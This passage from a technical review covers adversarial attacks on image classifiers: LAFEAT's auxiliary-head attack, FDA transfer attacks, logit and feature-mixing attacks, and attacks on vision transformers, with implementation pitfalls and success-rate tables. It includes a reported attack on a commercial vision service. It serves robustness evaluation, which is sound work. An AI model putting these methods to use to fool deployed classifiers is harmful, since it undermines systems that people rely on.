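With one set of scaled logits, the true class always leads its nearest rival by 1. For ten classes, this keeps the true class's probability between 0.23 (all nine rivals tied) and 0.73 (eight of them far behind), so cross-entropy cannot saturate. Yu and colleagues also prefer this surrogate loss to the DLR loss because every class contributes to it, whereas DLR uses at most four logits, and fewer when the image is still correctly classified.

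Dividing by the margin also puts the two classifiers on a common scale. An equal mixture of the raw logits would be (21, 15.75, 5), with a margin of 5.25. The output contributes 5 of that and the head 0.25, so the head would have less than 5% of the influence despite its weight of one half. Rescaling the mixture afterwards, as the paper's equation does, does not change that proportion.

In the gradient, the scaling appears as a factor on each classifier:

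$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j (p_j-\mathbb 1[j=y])\left(\frac{1-\beta}{m_{\text{out}}}\nabla_x z_{\text{out},j}+\frac{\beta}{m_{\text{head}}}\nabla_x z_{\text{head},j}\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the mixture's probability for class $j$, $\mathbb 1[j=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and the margins are treated as constants. As a classifier nears a mistake, its margin shrinks and its share of the gradient grows. This is useful for the output, because the attack concentrates on causing the misclassification. For the head, it can also hinder the attack, because a head with a margin of 0.01 can dominate the gradient for several steps while the output is still far from a mistake.

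That is one reason to switch the head off once it is wrong. Yu and colleagues give a simpler reason, that it gets to the real objective faster. The algorithm checks the margin at every iteration, so it returns to the mixture if later steps make the head right again. If the head misclassifies the original image, the attack starts on the output alone.

When code handles many images at once and the head's margin for one of them is exactly zero, multiplying the result of the division by a weight of zero gives an undefined number, which can spoil that image's gradient. Replacing every non-positive head margin with 1 before the division avoids this without changing the intended loss.

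### Hold the margin constant

The gradient formula above treats the margins as constants, but neither the paper's equation nor its pseudocode marks them as such. Unless the programmer excludes them, an automatic differentiation library will differentiate the margins too, and the untargeted attack will then have the wrong objective.

To see why, consider the output alone. Its surrogate loss is

$$L=\log\Big(1+e^{-1}+\sum_{j\ne y,r}e^{-(z_y-z_j)/m}\Big)$$

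where $r$ is the runner-up and $m=z_y-z_r$. The runner-up always contributes $e^{-1}$, however close it is to the true class, so the attack gains nothing directly by closing the gap. It can raise the loss by making $m$ larger, which pushes the network further from a mistake.

For example, if the logits are (40, 30, 10), raising the true logit from 40 to 41 makes the classification safer. If the code recomputes the margin as 11, the loss rises from 0.349 to 0.356, so the attack will wrongly raise the true logit. If the code keeps the margin at 10, the loss falls to 0.321, so the attack will correctly lower the true logit.

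With only two classes, the mistake is even easier to see. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.313, for every image the network classifies correctly, so the gradient is zero. Mixing in a head doesn't help, because each rival's scaled gap is at least 1 in both classifiers and therefore in the mixture.

The remedy is to recompute the margin at every iteration but block the gradient through it, which PyTorch does with a `detach` call. Yu and colleagues got strong results from untargeted attacks, which suggests that they treated the margin as a constant when computing the gradient. Finding that call in the LAFEAT code would confirm this. Another way to check is to test the loss on a pair of two-class logits, where a gradient of zero means that the margin is being differentiated.

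This bug might go unnoticed in the targeted version of the attack. When the target is the runner-up and there are other classes, shrinking the margin raises the target's probability, so a targeted run can still succeed. If an untargeted run does much worse than the targeted ones, the margin is worth inspecting.

### Moving the image

The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, the full width of a pixel's allowed range, and decreases linearly. With $\epsilon=8/255$ and 100 iterations, the first step is 16/255, the step at iteration 50 is 8/255, and the last is 0.16/255. Early steps can move a pixel across its whole range, while late steps make fine adjustments.

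Because the schedule depends on $I$, stopping a long run early differs from doing a short run. After 100 iterations of a 1,000-iteration attack, the step size is still 90% of its initial value, while a 100-iteration attack has finished its fine adjustments. Comparisons between attack lengths should therefore use a separate run for each length.

The momentum rule comes from APGD. It makes a trial step from the current image and then combines that with the previous movement:

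$$v=P(\hat x_i+\alpha_i g),\qquad \hat x_{i+1}=P\big(\hat x_i+\nu(v-\hat x_i)+(1-\nu)(\hat x_i-\hat x_{i-1})\big)$$

Yu and colleagues set $\nu=0.75$, so the update combines three quarters of the trial movement with one quarter of the previous movement. The first iteration has no previous movement, so that term is zero. Dong and colleagues' momentum instead adds up gradients before taking the sign.

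For example, a pixel starts at its original value, again with $\epsilon=8/255$. If the first gradient is positive, the trial step adds 16/255, the projection cuts this to 8/255, and the pixel moves three quarters of that distance, to +6/255. If the next gradient is negative, the trial step ends at −8/255. The pixel moves only to −3/255, because momentum carries over part of the first movement, whereas without momentum it would move to −8/255.

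The printed pseudocode differs slightly from this, apparently by mistake. It starts each trial step from the previous trial point instead of the current image, and it sets the first trial point to zero, which taken literally is a black image. After the first step and the projection, every pixel brighter than $3\epsilon$ would be at the bottom of its allowed range, regardless of the gradient. The attack could recover quickly with large early steps, but starting from $\hat x_i$, as in APGD, is safer.

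The stopping rule drops each image as soon as the network misclassifies it, which saves most of the computation on weak models. Images misclassified from the start drop out immediately, which is correct because robust accuracy counts them as errors anyway. The check runs at the start of each iteration, so the loop never tests the last image, $\hat x_I$. The rule also accepts a margin of exactly zero, where the true class ties with a rival and the software may still pick the true class.

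For both reasons, the original network should classify all the finished images again. Images returned at the first success often lie just across the decision boundary, so a small change in rounding can undo the attack. Yu and colleagues' released code clips its saved images a second time to correct floating-point errors that would push them over the budget. The final classification must come after that clipping and use the exact files that the evaluator will report.

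### Choosing the layer

To choose a layer, Yu and colleagues try each head in turn, giving it equal weight with the output, and keep the one that works best across all the images under attack. A wide residual network with 34 layers has 15 residual blocks, so the full search takes 15 attacks on the data set. The penultimate residual block was the weakest for most of the defences, and they suggest using it without a search when computation is limited.

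The paper doesn't explain why the penultimate block works well, but there is a plausible reason. In these networks, the final classifier averages each channel and applies a linear layer, as the auxiliary heads do, so a head on the last block would nearly duplicate it and add little to the gradient. After a block near the input, more layers remain that could correct or discard the damage. The penultimate block represents the image differently from the output but is close enough to it that errors there are likely to carry through.

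Prototype Conformity Loss was an exception, as its weakest point was the sixth-last block, and attacks using that block converged faster. This defence is designed to restrict the network's hidden features, so it is not too surprising that the usual layer was a poor choice. An evaluator facing a defence of this kind should search for the weakest layer.

The search for the best layer can use a subset of the images to save time. With 500 images and a robust accuracy around 50%, the standard error of each accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. Comparing the layers on the same images cancels some of that noise, but a small difference doesn't establish which layer is best. If the results are close, it is better to run the attack with the best two or three layers on the remaining images.

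An attacker can also legitimately choose the layer on the same test images that are used for the final score, because the question is whether an adversarial example exists for each of them. Any image that fools the network within the budget proves that one does, however the attacker found it. In ordinary machine learning, by contrast, tuning on test data gives an inflated result that may not hold for new data. A comparison of how much computation two attacks need should still include the extra computation used to choose the layer.

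### Choosing β

Yu and colleagues plotted accuracy against $\beta$ for three defences (Neural Level Sets, Feature Scattering and Prototype Conformity Loss), using the most effective layer in each, and found that the best $\beta$ differed among them. They took this as proof that the search is necessary.

A small change to the earlier example shows how $\beta$ can alter the direction of the attack. If the output's logits stay at (40, 30, 10) but the head's become (2, 0, 1.5), the head's runner-up is the third class, and the scaled logits are (4, 3, 1) and (4, 0, 3). An equal mixture is (4, 1.5, 2), which makes the third class the runner-up, even though its logit in the network's output is 30 below the true class's. With $\beta=0.25$ the mixture is (4, 2.25, 1.5), and the second class is the runner-up again.

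Following the head toward a remote class wastes iterations if the output's gradient is sound, but if the output is misleading, the head may point toward a class that is easier to reach than the output's logits suggest. When the head and the output disagree, the guarantee against saturation also no longer holds, because the true class can lead by much more than 1 in the mixture. In the equal mixture above, it leads by 2 and has a probability of 0.82.

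Yu and colleagues start with $\beta=0.5$, then try the other values on the images for which the attack has not yet succeeded. The attack needs to succeed with only one value per image, so the search doesn't have to find the best setting for the whole model. Ten values at 100 iterations each take at most 1,000 iterations per image, and far fewer when the first value works. Including $\beta=0$ is useful because it gives an output-only attack with the same loss, schedule and momentum. Running that attack separately on all the images also directly measures how much the head adds.

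### Trying every wrong class

The untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever class is nearest at the start, and it can get stuck there when another class would have been reachable. The multi-targeted variant deals with this by attempting each wrong class separately. After the untargeted attack, it takes the surviving images and maximises

$$L_k=-L(\tilde z/t,\,k)$$

for each wrong class $k$. This is the log-probability of class $k$ under the same scaled mixture. The margins in $\tilde z$ still compare the true class with its strongest rival, whatever the target is.

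In the original example, with mixed logits (4, 3, 0.5), the untargeted loss has gradient coefficients of −0.285, +0.263 and +0.022. Nearly all the upward push goes to the second class. If the target is the third class, the coefficients are −0.715, −0.263 and +0.978. The attack now pushes the second class down and the third up, so the image may follow a completely different path.

The targets only guide the search. An image counts as a success if the network assigns it to any wrong class, even one that was not the target in that run, and the attack can then stop.

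On CIFAR-10, the attack uses nine targets and one untargeted loss. With 100 iterations and six values of $\beta$, the upper limit is 100 × 6 × 10 = 6,000 iterations per image. The longest version Yu and colleagues tested, with 1,000 iterations and ten values of $\beta$, could take 100,000. They list the same limits for CIFAR-100, which match nine targets, although they describe using all 99. Anyone repeating the attack on a data set with many classes should state how many targets they used per image.

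### Models with no single chain of layers

LAFEAT assumes that an image passes through one sequence of layers. An ensemble defence gives the image to several networks and combines their outputs, for instance by averaging their probabilities, so there is no shared layer on which to put an auxiliary classifier. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) reports that LAFEAT cannot be applied to such defences.

An evaluator could presumably attach a head to each member network, but would then have to choose layers and weights for each one. Combining the members would be a harder problem. Many ensemble defences train their members to have different gradients, so that a change that fools one does not fool the others. Adding these gradients together can give a weak or inaccurate direction for the attack.

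MORA works on the members' outputs. During the attack, it reweights each member's gradient according to how easy that member is to attack and how much it affects the combined answer. An ensemble that averages its members' logits can be wrong even when most of them are right, because a few members with large errors can outweigh the rest. Under this attack, most of the ensemble defences tested on CIFAR-10 had robust accuracies at or near zero with a budget of 0.02, about 5/255.

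## Attacking an unseen model through a source model's hidden layers

LAFEAT can check at every iteration whether the model under test has misclassified the input. A transfer attack gets no such feedback from the target model, so it can overfit to the source model undetected.

To avoid this, FDA makes the source model's features at a middle layer resemble those of a chosen class $t$. The trained heads measure the resemblance.

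### The basic objective

Let $p_l(c\mid\hat x)$ be the probability that the head for class $c$ at layer $l$ gives to the image $\hat x$. The simplest version of the attack solves

$$\max_{\hat x}\;p_l(t\mid\hat x)$$

within the perturbation budget. In the first FDA paper, Inkawhich and colleagues do this with ten iterations of the momentum method and $\mu=1$. Each step is $\epsilon/10$, so ten steps cannot exceed the budget, and the printed update only clips pixels to the valid range. Anyone who keeps this step size but runs more iterations must add the projection back into the budget.

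The team's code minimises binary cross-entropy, $-\log p$, instead of maximising $p$ directly. If $s$ is the head's logit, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial s}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=-(1-p)$$

At the start of an attack, the head might give the target class a probability $p$ of 0.0001. The gradient of $p$ is then about 0.0001, while the gradient of the cross-entropy is close to −1. The momentum method rescales every gradient, so this difference matters only when the objective has other terms, whose published weights are meant for the cross-entropy version.

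### Moving away from the original image

Features can satisfy the head for class $t$ and still contain strong evidence for the original class $y$. Inkawhich and colleagues tried two additions that deal with this. "Minimise source" (FDA+ms) also lowers the probability of the original class:

$$\max_{\hat x}\;\lambda\,p_l(t\mid\hat x)-(1-\lambda)\,p_l(y\mid\hat x)$$

It needs a trained head for $y$ as well as for $t$, and the team set $\lambda=0.8$. "Feature disruption" (FDA+fd) needs only the head for $t$. It rewards any movement away from the original features:

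$$\max_{\hat x}\;p_l(t\mid\hat x)+\eta\,D_l(\hat x),\qquad D_l(\hat x)=\frac{\|z^{(l)}(\hat x)-z^{(l)}(x)\|_2}{\|z^{(l)}(x)\|_2}$$

The team found the weight $\eta = 0.000001$ by experiment and did not explain why such a small value works, but the gradients suggest a reason. Once the head is almost certain of class $t$, the factor $1-p$ is close to zero and the head's gradient nearly vanishes, while the disruption gradient does not. The momentum method then rescales whatever gradient remains to the same size as the earlier ones. So the head probably sets the direction at first, and the disruption term takes over after the head saturates.

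At the first iteration $\hat x$ equals $x$, so $D_l$ is zero and its derivative is undefined. PyTorch's built-in norm returns a zero gradient here, but a hand-written square root of summed squares returns NaN, which makes the attack fail. Adding a little random noise to the starting point also avoids the problem.

### Results from a single layer

To find the best layer of each source model to attack from, Inkawhich and colleagues tested every layer they had probed, using ten ImageNet classes. At each layer, they perturbed validation images from each class toward the other nine. The perturbation budget was 16/255, which is usual for targeted transfer attacks but twice what is typical for CIFAR-10.

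The average targeted success rate was 34% with the best DenseNet-121 layer, 18% with the best ResNet-50 layer, and 2.3% with the best VGG19 layer. The best DenseNet-121 layer was the end of the third of four dense blocks, and the best ResNet-50 layer was the fifth of six residual blocks in the third of four stages. As with the Activation Attack, the best layer depended on the source model, not the target model.

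Attacks from early layers caused many errors but rarely produced the target class, because later layers amplified the perturbation without keeping its direction toward that class. Attacks from the last layers mostly changed the end of the source network. The best layers already separated the classes well, but the outputs of their auxiliary classifiers did not yet closely match the network's own.

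For the test on all 1,000 classes, the team attacked from the best layers of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, gave each image a random target class, and averaged the results over four random sets of 10,000 images. Each cell below shows the percentage of images the target model misclassified, followed by the targeted success rate.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 to VGG19 | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 to VGG19 |
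|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum at the output | 45.5 / 2.2 | 48.6 / 1.4 | 44.3 / 2.9 | 46.7 / 1.3 |
| FDA | 64.3 / 18.1 | 64.9 / 15.5 | 56.4 / 12.6 | 54.6 / 6.9 |
| FDA+ms | 91.9 / 23.4 | 91.9 / 21.7 | 87.3 / 15.9 | 85.3 / 10.2 |
| FDA+fd | 81.7 / 30.9 | 81.2 / 29.0 | 82.6 / 24.3 | 78.9 / 15.9 |

Minimising the source class caused the most errors, but feature disruption more often made the model predict the chosen class. Anyone choosing a variant for a targeted attack by error rate alone would therefore pick the wrong one.

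### Why a middle layer is not enough

Trained heads can also show where an attack loses its effect. Inkawhich and colleagues measured how much the attack changed each head's probability for the target class, layer by layer, in both the source model and the target model, which had its own heads. The measurements on the target model are more informative because the attack never optimised against those heads.

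In their later work, Inkawhich and colleagues averaged this difference over 5,000 adversarial images per attack. The momentum attack at the output changed only the last few layers of the source network and had little effect anywhere in the target network. The single-layer FDA strongly affected the middle of both networks, but its effect fell sharply in the last few layers. Features at a middle layer could be assigned to the target class with nearly 100% probability and still lead to a different final prediction.

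Like LPGD, the single-layer attack ignores everything after layer $l$. The later attack therefore adds the source model's own output to the objective, along with heads at several depths:

$$\max_{\hat x}\;\sum_{l\in\mathcal L}\lambda_l\big[p_l(t\mid\hat x)+\eta\,D_l(\hat x)\big]-\gamma\,H(f(\hat x),t)$$

Here $\mathcal L$ is the set of $N$ chosen layers, each with weight $\lambda_l=1/N$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy between the source model's output and class $t$. The name FDA⁽⁵⁾+xent means five layers plus the cross-entropy term. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.0001 for both source models, and $\eta$ to 0.00001 for ResNet-50 and 0.000001 for DenseNet-121.

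In the measurements, adding the output term raised the probability of the target class in the final layers, where the single-layer attack had been failing. Adding a head near the input increased the effect in early layers, and adding one near the output increased it in late layers.

### Results from several layers

For each pair of models, the main test used 15,000 ImageNet validation images that both source and target classified correctly. The team attacked each image toward five random classes, so each figure below averages 75,000 attacks. Every attack ran for ten iterations with a step size of 2/255 and a maximum perturbation of 16/255. The source is ResNet-50, and the figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

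| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum at the output | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Momentum with more weight on skip connections | 4.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| FDA, one layer | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| FDA, five layers | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |
| FDA, one layer, with output | 40.3 | 24.9 | 42.3 | 13.2 |
| FDA, five layers, with output | 57.9 | 43.5 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

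With DenseNet-121 as the target, adding the output term to a single layer helped slightly more than adding four more layers of heads. The output term needs no training, so an evaluator with limited computing resources should add it first. However, it reduces the overall error rate a little, from 90.3% to 84.4% in the single-layer case.

The starting figure of 19.4% is low for this method. In the first paper, FDA with disruption reached 24.3% from the same ResNet-50 layer to the same target architecture. The later experiment used convolutional heads, larger steps, a different disruption weight and different images, and it is hard to say which of these lowered the success rate. The five-layer attack still more than doubles the success rate when compared with 24.3%.

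Inkawhich and colleagues also compared FDA, using a single source model, with attacks on the outputs of ensembles of up to five networks. FDA had the higher success rate in almost every case. The ensembles improved most when the researchers added a network from the target's family, which an attacker can't count on having.

Querying the target can raise the success rate further. The FDA direction served as the starting point for a method that estimates the target's gradient from its responses. With ResNet-50 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, success rose from 57.9% to 70.5% with 100 queries and 92.9% with 2,000. When the method started from the momentum attack instead, success reached only 14.9% with 2,000 queries. Evaluators should report results that use queries separately, because they no longer measure transfer alone.

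### Choosing the layers

Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers by greedy search. They attacked 200 held-out images using each candidate layer in turn and kept the best layer. Then they tried adding each remaining layer to it, kept the best pair, and continued this way to five layers, where the improvement levelled off.

Choosing five of 14 candidate layers this way takes 60 trials, whereas testing every possible set of five would take 2,002. But each candidate layer needs trained heads, so the search can require more training than the final attack. Limiting the search to ten target classes keeps the number of heads to 140.

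For ResNet-50, the search started with the fifth block of the third stage, which had performed best in the earlier sweep with fully connected heads. It then added the end of the second stage, the second and sixth blocks of the third stage, and the third block of the second stage, but no layer from the final stage. For DenseNet-121, the five layers ranged from the second dense block to the middle of the fourth.

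Two hundred images are too few to settle small differences between layers. In the full test, adding the fifth ResNet-50 layer raised success on DenseNet-121 from 57.3% to only 57.9% and lowered success on ResNet-152 from 53.2% to 51.6%. Four layers would do nearly as well with 20% less head training.

The team tuned the ResNet-50 layers with DenseNet-121 as a stand-in for the target, then used the same layers against every other network. The 57.9% therefore comes from the architecture used for tuning, and the figures for VGG16, ResNet-152 and MobileNetV2 are better examples of attacks on an unseen model.

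The best layers can change when the source's training data changes, even if its architecture stays the same. For a ResNet-50 trained on 15 broad classes, the search began with the first block of the final stage, which is deeper than any layer it picked for the 1,000-class version. An evaluator should therefore repeat the search for every newly trained source. The evidence that the target makes little difference comes entirely from convolutional networks.

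### When the models have different training data

Most transfer experiments train the source and target on the same images, which gives the attacker an unrealistic advantage. To test this, Inkawhich and colleagues built smaller data sets from ImageNet. Sets A and B each had 15 broad classes. They shared ten classes but no images. For example, the "bird" class in set A included juncos and magpies, while set B's included robins and chickadees. Set C had 20 broad classes.

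In the table below, the source is always a ResNet-50 and the target a DenseNet-121. The figures are targeted success rates in per cent.

| Source data | Target data | Momentum at the output | FDA, five layers | FDA, five layers, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 19.2 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| B | A | 11.4 | 54.0 | 56.2 |
| A | B | 11.7 | 61.9 | 63.1 |
| All of ImageNet | A | 2.7 | 45.5 | 37.5 |
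| All of ImageNet | B | 3.3 | 45.5 | 36.3 |
| A | All of ImageNet | 0.9 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| C | All of ImageNet | 2.7 | 22.4 | 23.9 |

When the target model was trained on set A, switching to a source model trained on none of the same images cut the attack's success rate from 77.8% to 56.2%. Both sets came from ImageNet, so they shared its style of photograph and its labelling process. An attacker who collects images independently would probably succeed less often.

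The output term made the attack less effective when the source had 1,000 classes and the target had only 15. To aim for "bird", the attack picked a bird species at random and pushed the source's output toward it. This may have hurt because the target doesn't distinguish between bird species as the source does. The source's middle layers still carried useful information about birds in general.

The figures in the last two rows are low partly because the scoring was strict. When the target class was "dog", for instance, an attack counted as a success only if the full ImageNet model chose one of the five breeds in the source's dog class, rather than any dog breed.

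### Longer attacks at the output

FDA's large advantage over the momentum attack depends on how strong that baseline was. Ten iterations were normal at the time. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the team that came third in the targeted track reports that ten-iteration attacks crafted on single models, tested on 1,000 images, almost never made a different model predict the chosen class.

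Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argued that targeted attacks had been stopped too early. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones keep improving for hundreds of iterations. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss, which saturates as the source model becomes confident in class $t$, with the negative logit $-z_t$. The gradient of this loss with respect to $z_t$ is always −1, so extra iterations remain useful. The other logits could also rise, but the loss worked well in these experiments.

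Zhao and colleagues also combined momentum with two forms of image augmentation. One, called diverse inputs, randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient calculation. The other smooths the gradient to approximate small shifts of the image. Diverse inputs alone made targeted transfer much more successful, but momentum alone made little difference. Of these techniques, FDA's main baseline used only momentum.

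The next table compares their results with FDA's. The numbers in the headings are iteration counts, and the cells are targeted success rates in per cent at a budget of 16/255.

| Source and target | Momentum, 10 | FDA, five layers, with output, 10 | Logit, 20 | Logit, 100 | Logit, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 3.0 | 57.9 | 29.3 | 63.3 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 1.5 | 43.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
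| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 2.3 | 50.1 | 17.2 | 39.7 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG16 | 1.3 | 48.0 | 13.5 | 35.3 | 38.7 |

The logit attack passes FDA within 100 iterations when ResNet-50 is the source model, but is still behind after 300 when the source is DenseNet-121. The two teams used different images and targets, and their versions of VGG16 may differ, so gaps of a few points mean little. The table shows that most of FDA's apparent tenfold advantage came from a weak baseline, but not that a simple attack always beats one with trained heads.

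The logit figures themselves are reliable. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports a separate run of the same attack from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with average success rates over five repetitions of 31.4%, 64.0% and 71.8% at 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

Because FDA's code was not public, Zhao and colleagues compared their logit attack directly with FDA only on unbounded images, which start from random noise and have no perturbation budget. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit attack reached 84.1% and plain cross-entropy with augmentation reached 69.3%, compared with FDA's published 65.8%.

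Cross-entropy had reached only 10.1% in the corresponding experiment by Inkawhich and colleagues. Both teams allowed the same number of iterations, so a longer attack can't explain the difference. Augmentation is the most likely cause. FDA had no augmentation either. None of these papers makes a fair comparison, which would give both methods diverse inputs and several hundred iterations, then test them within a normal budget.

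Computation also affects the choice. Training FDA heads for one target class at five layers takes about 2.56 million forward passes through the source network. The extra 290 iterations of a long logit attack take about as much computation as 580 forward passes per image, if a backward pass takes as much as a forward one. By that rough estimate, training the heads takes less computation only when more than about 4,400 images share a target class. For a test of 1,000 images with 1,000 different targets, the logit attack needs far less computation.

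The choice of target class can also change the ranking of attacks. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the class the model already ranked second, cross-entropy succeeded 89.9% of the time and the logit loss 83.8%. For the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy succeeded 25.1% of the time and the logit loss 52.8%. Randomly chosen targets lie between these extremes. Letting the attack choose an easy target therefore gives an evaluator little evidence of how it would perform on harder ones.

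The team also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system, using perturbations computed on four source networks together. The logit attack put the target class among the returned labels for 18 of 100 images, compared with 7 for cross-entropy. Even a strong attack on public ImageNet models loses much of its effect on a system whose training data and labels are unknown.

Researchers still run targeted attacks for only a few iterations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) lists ten iterations for its attacks on classifiers, including the targeted ones. Before concluding from such results that a model resists targeted transfer, an evaluator should check how the success rate changes with the number of iterations.

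### Current results on targeted transfer

The most useful recent comparison is by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They ran targeted attacks for 300 iterations on 1,000 images, with a budget of 16/255 and usually a ResNet-50 source. The table gives some of their targeted success rates (%). The last column averages the rates across all seven undefended models other than the source.

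| Attack | Main idea | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | Adjusts features at a middle layer | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 9.2 |
| Logit | Raises the target logit | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 | 14.6 |
| TTP | Trains an image generator | 71.8 | 32.8 | 8.0 | 30.5 | 36.6 |
| CFM | Mixes in features of clean images | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
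| Everywhere | Attacks many regions of the image | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 | 54.0 |
| M3D | Trains a generator against two classifiers | 89.2 | 59.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| L2T | Transforms the input image | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

FDA is missing from these targeted results, so its current rank is unknown. Its older figures aren't comparable, because the logit attack succeeds against VGG-16 22.8% of the time here but did so 62.7% of the time in the work by Zhao and colleagues. Here the logit attack fools even its ResNet-50 source only 57.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights, whose training used stronger augmentation and made the models more robust. That may explain much of the drop, and it might lower FDA's success rate too.

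In Wang and colleagues' results, FFT, which works at a middle layer, does worse than the logit attack on all seven unseen models. Clean Feature Mixup (CFM) does much better, but it computes its loss at the output and changes the features only to make the attack less likely to overfit. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that changing intermediate features consistently works better than changing the output logits.

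As *Introducing Competition to Boost the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes it, CFM stores the features of clean images and randomly mixes them into the source's convolutional and fully connected layers during the attack:

$$\tilde z^{(l)}=(1-\alpha)\odot z^{(l)}(\hat x)+\alpha\odot z^{(l)}(x_c)$$

Here $x_c$ is another clean image, $\alpha$ contains a random mixing ratio for each channel, and $\odot$ is element-wise multiplication. The perturbation must produce class $t$ despite this interference, which discourages it from depending on a few features specific to the source. The method needs no labelled training set and no heads.

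*Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) adds interference that the attack learns as it runs. The attack updates the image to lower the loss for class $t$, while updating small perturbations inside the network to raise it. Both updates use the same backward pass, and only a random selection of layers changes at each iteration, so the extra computation is modest. The attack's average success rate over 14 unseen models was higher than CFM's.

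Liang and colleagues deliberately leave out attacks that train auxiliary modules, because their setting gives the attacker no training data. That threat model is reasonable, but training may still help an evaluator who has the data. M3D, which trains a generator, beats CFM on six of the seven unseen models. L2T, which Wang and colleagues class among the attacks designed for untargeted use, does better than M3D on average without a trained generator.

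An evaluator starting now should run L2T or CFM before training FDA heads. The heads add to the evaluation if they then fool the unseen model on images where the other attacks fail. Wang and colleagues also advise saving the perturbed images in an ordinary image format before testing them, since an attack can depend on fractional pixel values that such a file would not keep.

Targeted transfer does not work against every model. On an adversarially trained network, all but one of the attacks in the benchmark succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. The exception, OPS, has a listed rate of 45.2%, but its figures for all the defended models look like untargeted results copied into the wrong table.

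### Vision transformers

ViT, a vision transformer, is the hardest undefended model in the table for every attack to fool. It divides an image into patches and represents each as a vector called a token. An additional class token gathers information from the patches as they pass through a series of identical blocks. The classifier normally uses only the class token from the final block.

Naseer and colleagues studied transformers as source models in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021). Ordinary attacks computed on them transferred poorly, even when the source was large. They attributed the poor transfer to the attacks, which did not use the class information in earlier blocks.

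Their first remedy needs no training. The class token has the same length after every block, so the network's final classifier can make a prediction from each one. If $u^{(l)}$ is the class token after block $l$ and $h$ is the final classifier, an untargeted attack can maximise the sum of the losses:

$$\max_{\hat x}\;\sum_l L\big(h(u^{(l)}(\hat x)),y\big)$$

A single transformer therefore provides a series of classifiers to attack. This would not work directly in a convolutional network, because the number of channels and the grid size change with depth.

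The final classifier was trained on tokens from the last block, so its predictions from early blocks can be poor. Naseer and colleagues therefore train a small refinement module for each block while the transformer stays frozen. The module arranges the patch tokens in a grid, applies a convolution and averages the result. It also transforms the class token, adds it to that average and passes the sum to the final classifier.

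A refinement module does much the same job as an auxiliary head but covers all classes at once. A transformer with 12 blocks needs at most 12 modules, while FDA would need 12,000 binary heads to cover 1,000 ImageNet classes at every block. FDA's experiments used only convolutional networks, so its preferred layers offer little guidance for transformers. Using every block avoids the layer search.

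More recent work changes the transformer's internal calculations instead of adding classifiers. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues modify the token embeddings and attention maps during the forward pass. The attention maps control how much each token draws on the others. Like CFM, this method still computes the attack's loss at the output but changes the features that lead to it.

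## How much data, training and accuracy the auxiliary classifiers need

Yu and colleagues trained LAFEAT's heads on the network's whole training set until they converged, and Inkawhich and colleagues sampled about half a million images for each convolutional FDA head. Neither team reports how accurate the heads became, or how much less effective the attack is with less accurate heads. An evaluator with fewer images or less computing time needs to know both.

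Neither team compared more and less accurate heads at the same layer, so their results don't show whether improving a head's accuracy strengthens the attack. For transfer attacks, the layers with the most accurate heads are not the best ones to attack, and close agreement between a head and the network's own output seems to help mainly when the attack also uses a middle layer.

### Accuracy and the direction of the gradient

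An attack uses the gradient of an auxiliary classifier's score rather than its predictions, so a very inaccurate classifier can still have a good gradient.

Take an FDA head whose logit is $s(z)+b$, where $b$ is the bias of its last layer. The loss for the target class is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the image is $-(1-p)\nabla s$. The momentum method divides each gradient by its $\ell_1$ norm, which leaves

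$$-\frac{\nabla s}{\|\nabla s\|_1}$$

Neither $b$ nor $p$ appears in this expression. Subtracting 20 from the bias would make the fire-truck head classify nearly every image as negative, including images of fire trucks, and its accuracy on a balanced test set would fall to about 50%. But the attack would be the same at every step, apart from rounding.

This exact result holds only when the attack's objective consists of a single binary head. If the objective has other terms, $p$ affects how much weight the head has relative to them. In a multi-class head, changing one class's bias can also change which competing class the attack moves the input toward.

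Conversely, an accurate head can have a useless gradient. Suppose one channel at layer $l$ separates cats from dogs, but the next layer gives that channel a weight of zero. A head can classify well using this channel, but an attack through the head would then change a channel that has no effect on the network's output. The head's accuracy measures the class information in layer $l$, but the attack depends on how later layers use that information.

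Accuracy matters more directly in LAFEAT, because its algorithm switches the head off for any image the head misclassifies. If a head is right on 60% of the images that the network classifies correctly, the attack on the other 40% starts with the network's output alone. The algorithm may also switch off a head after a few steps if the head is accurate on clean images but easy to fool.

An evaluator can record how often an auxiliary classifier is active during the attack. A classifier active in only 5% of iterations might still matter if those come early, when the steps are largest. If it is inactive from the start on most images, the run is mostly an attack on the network's output.

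### How many training images

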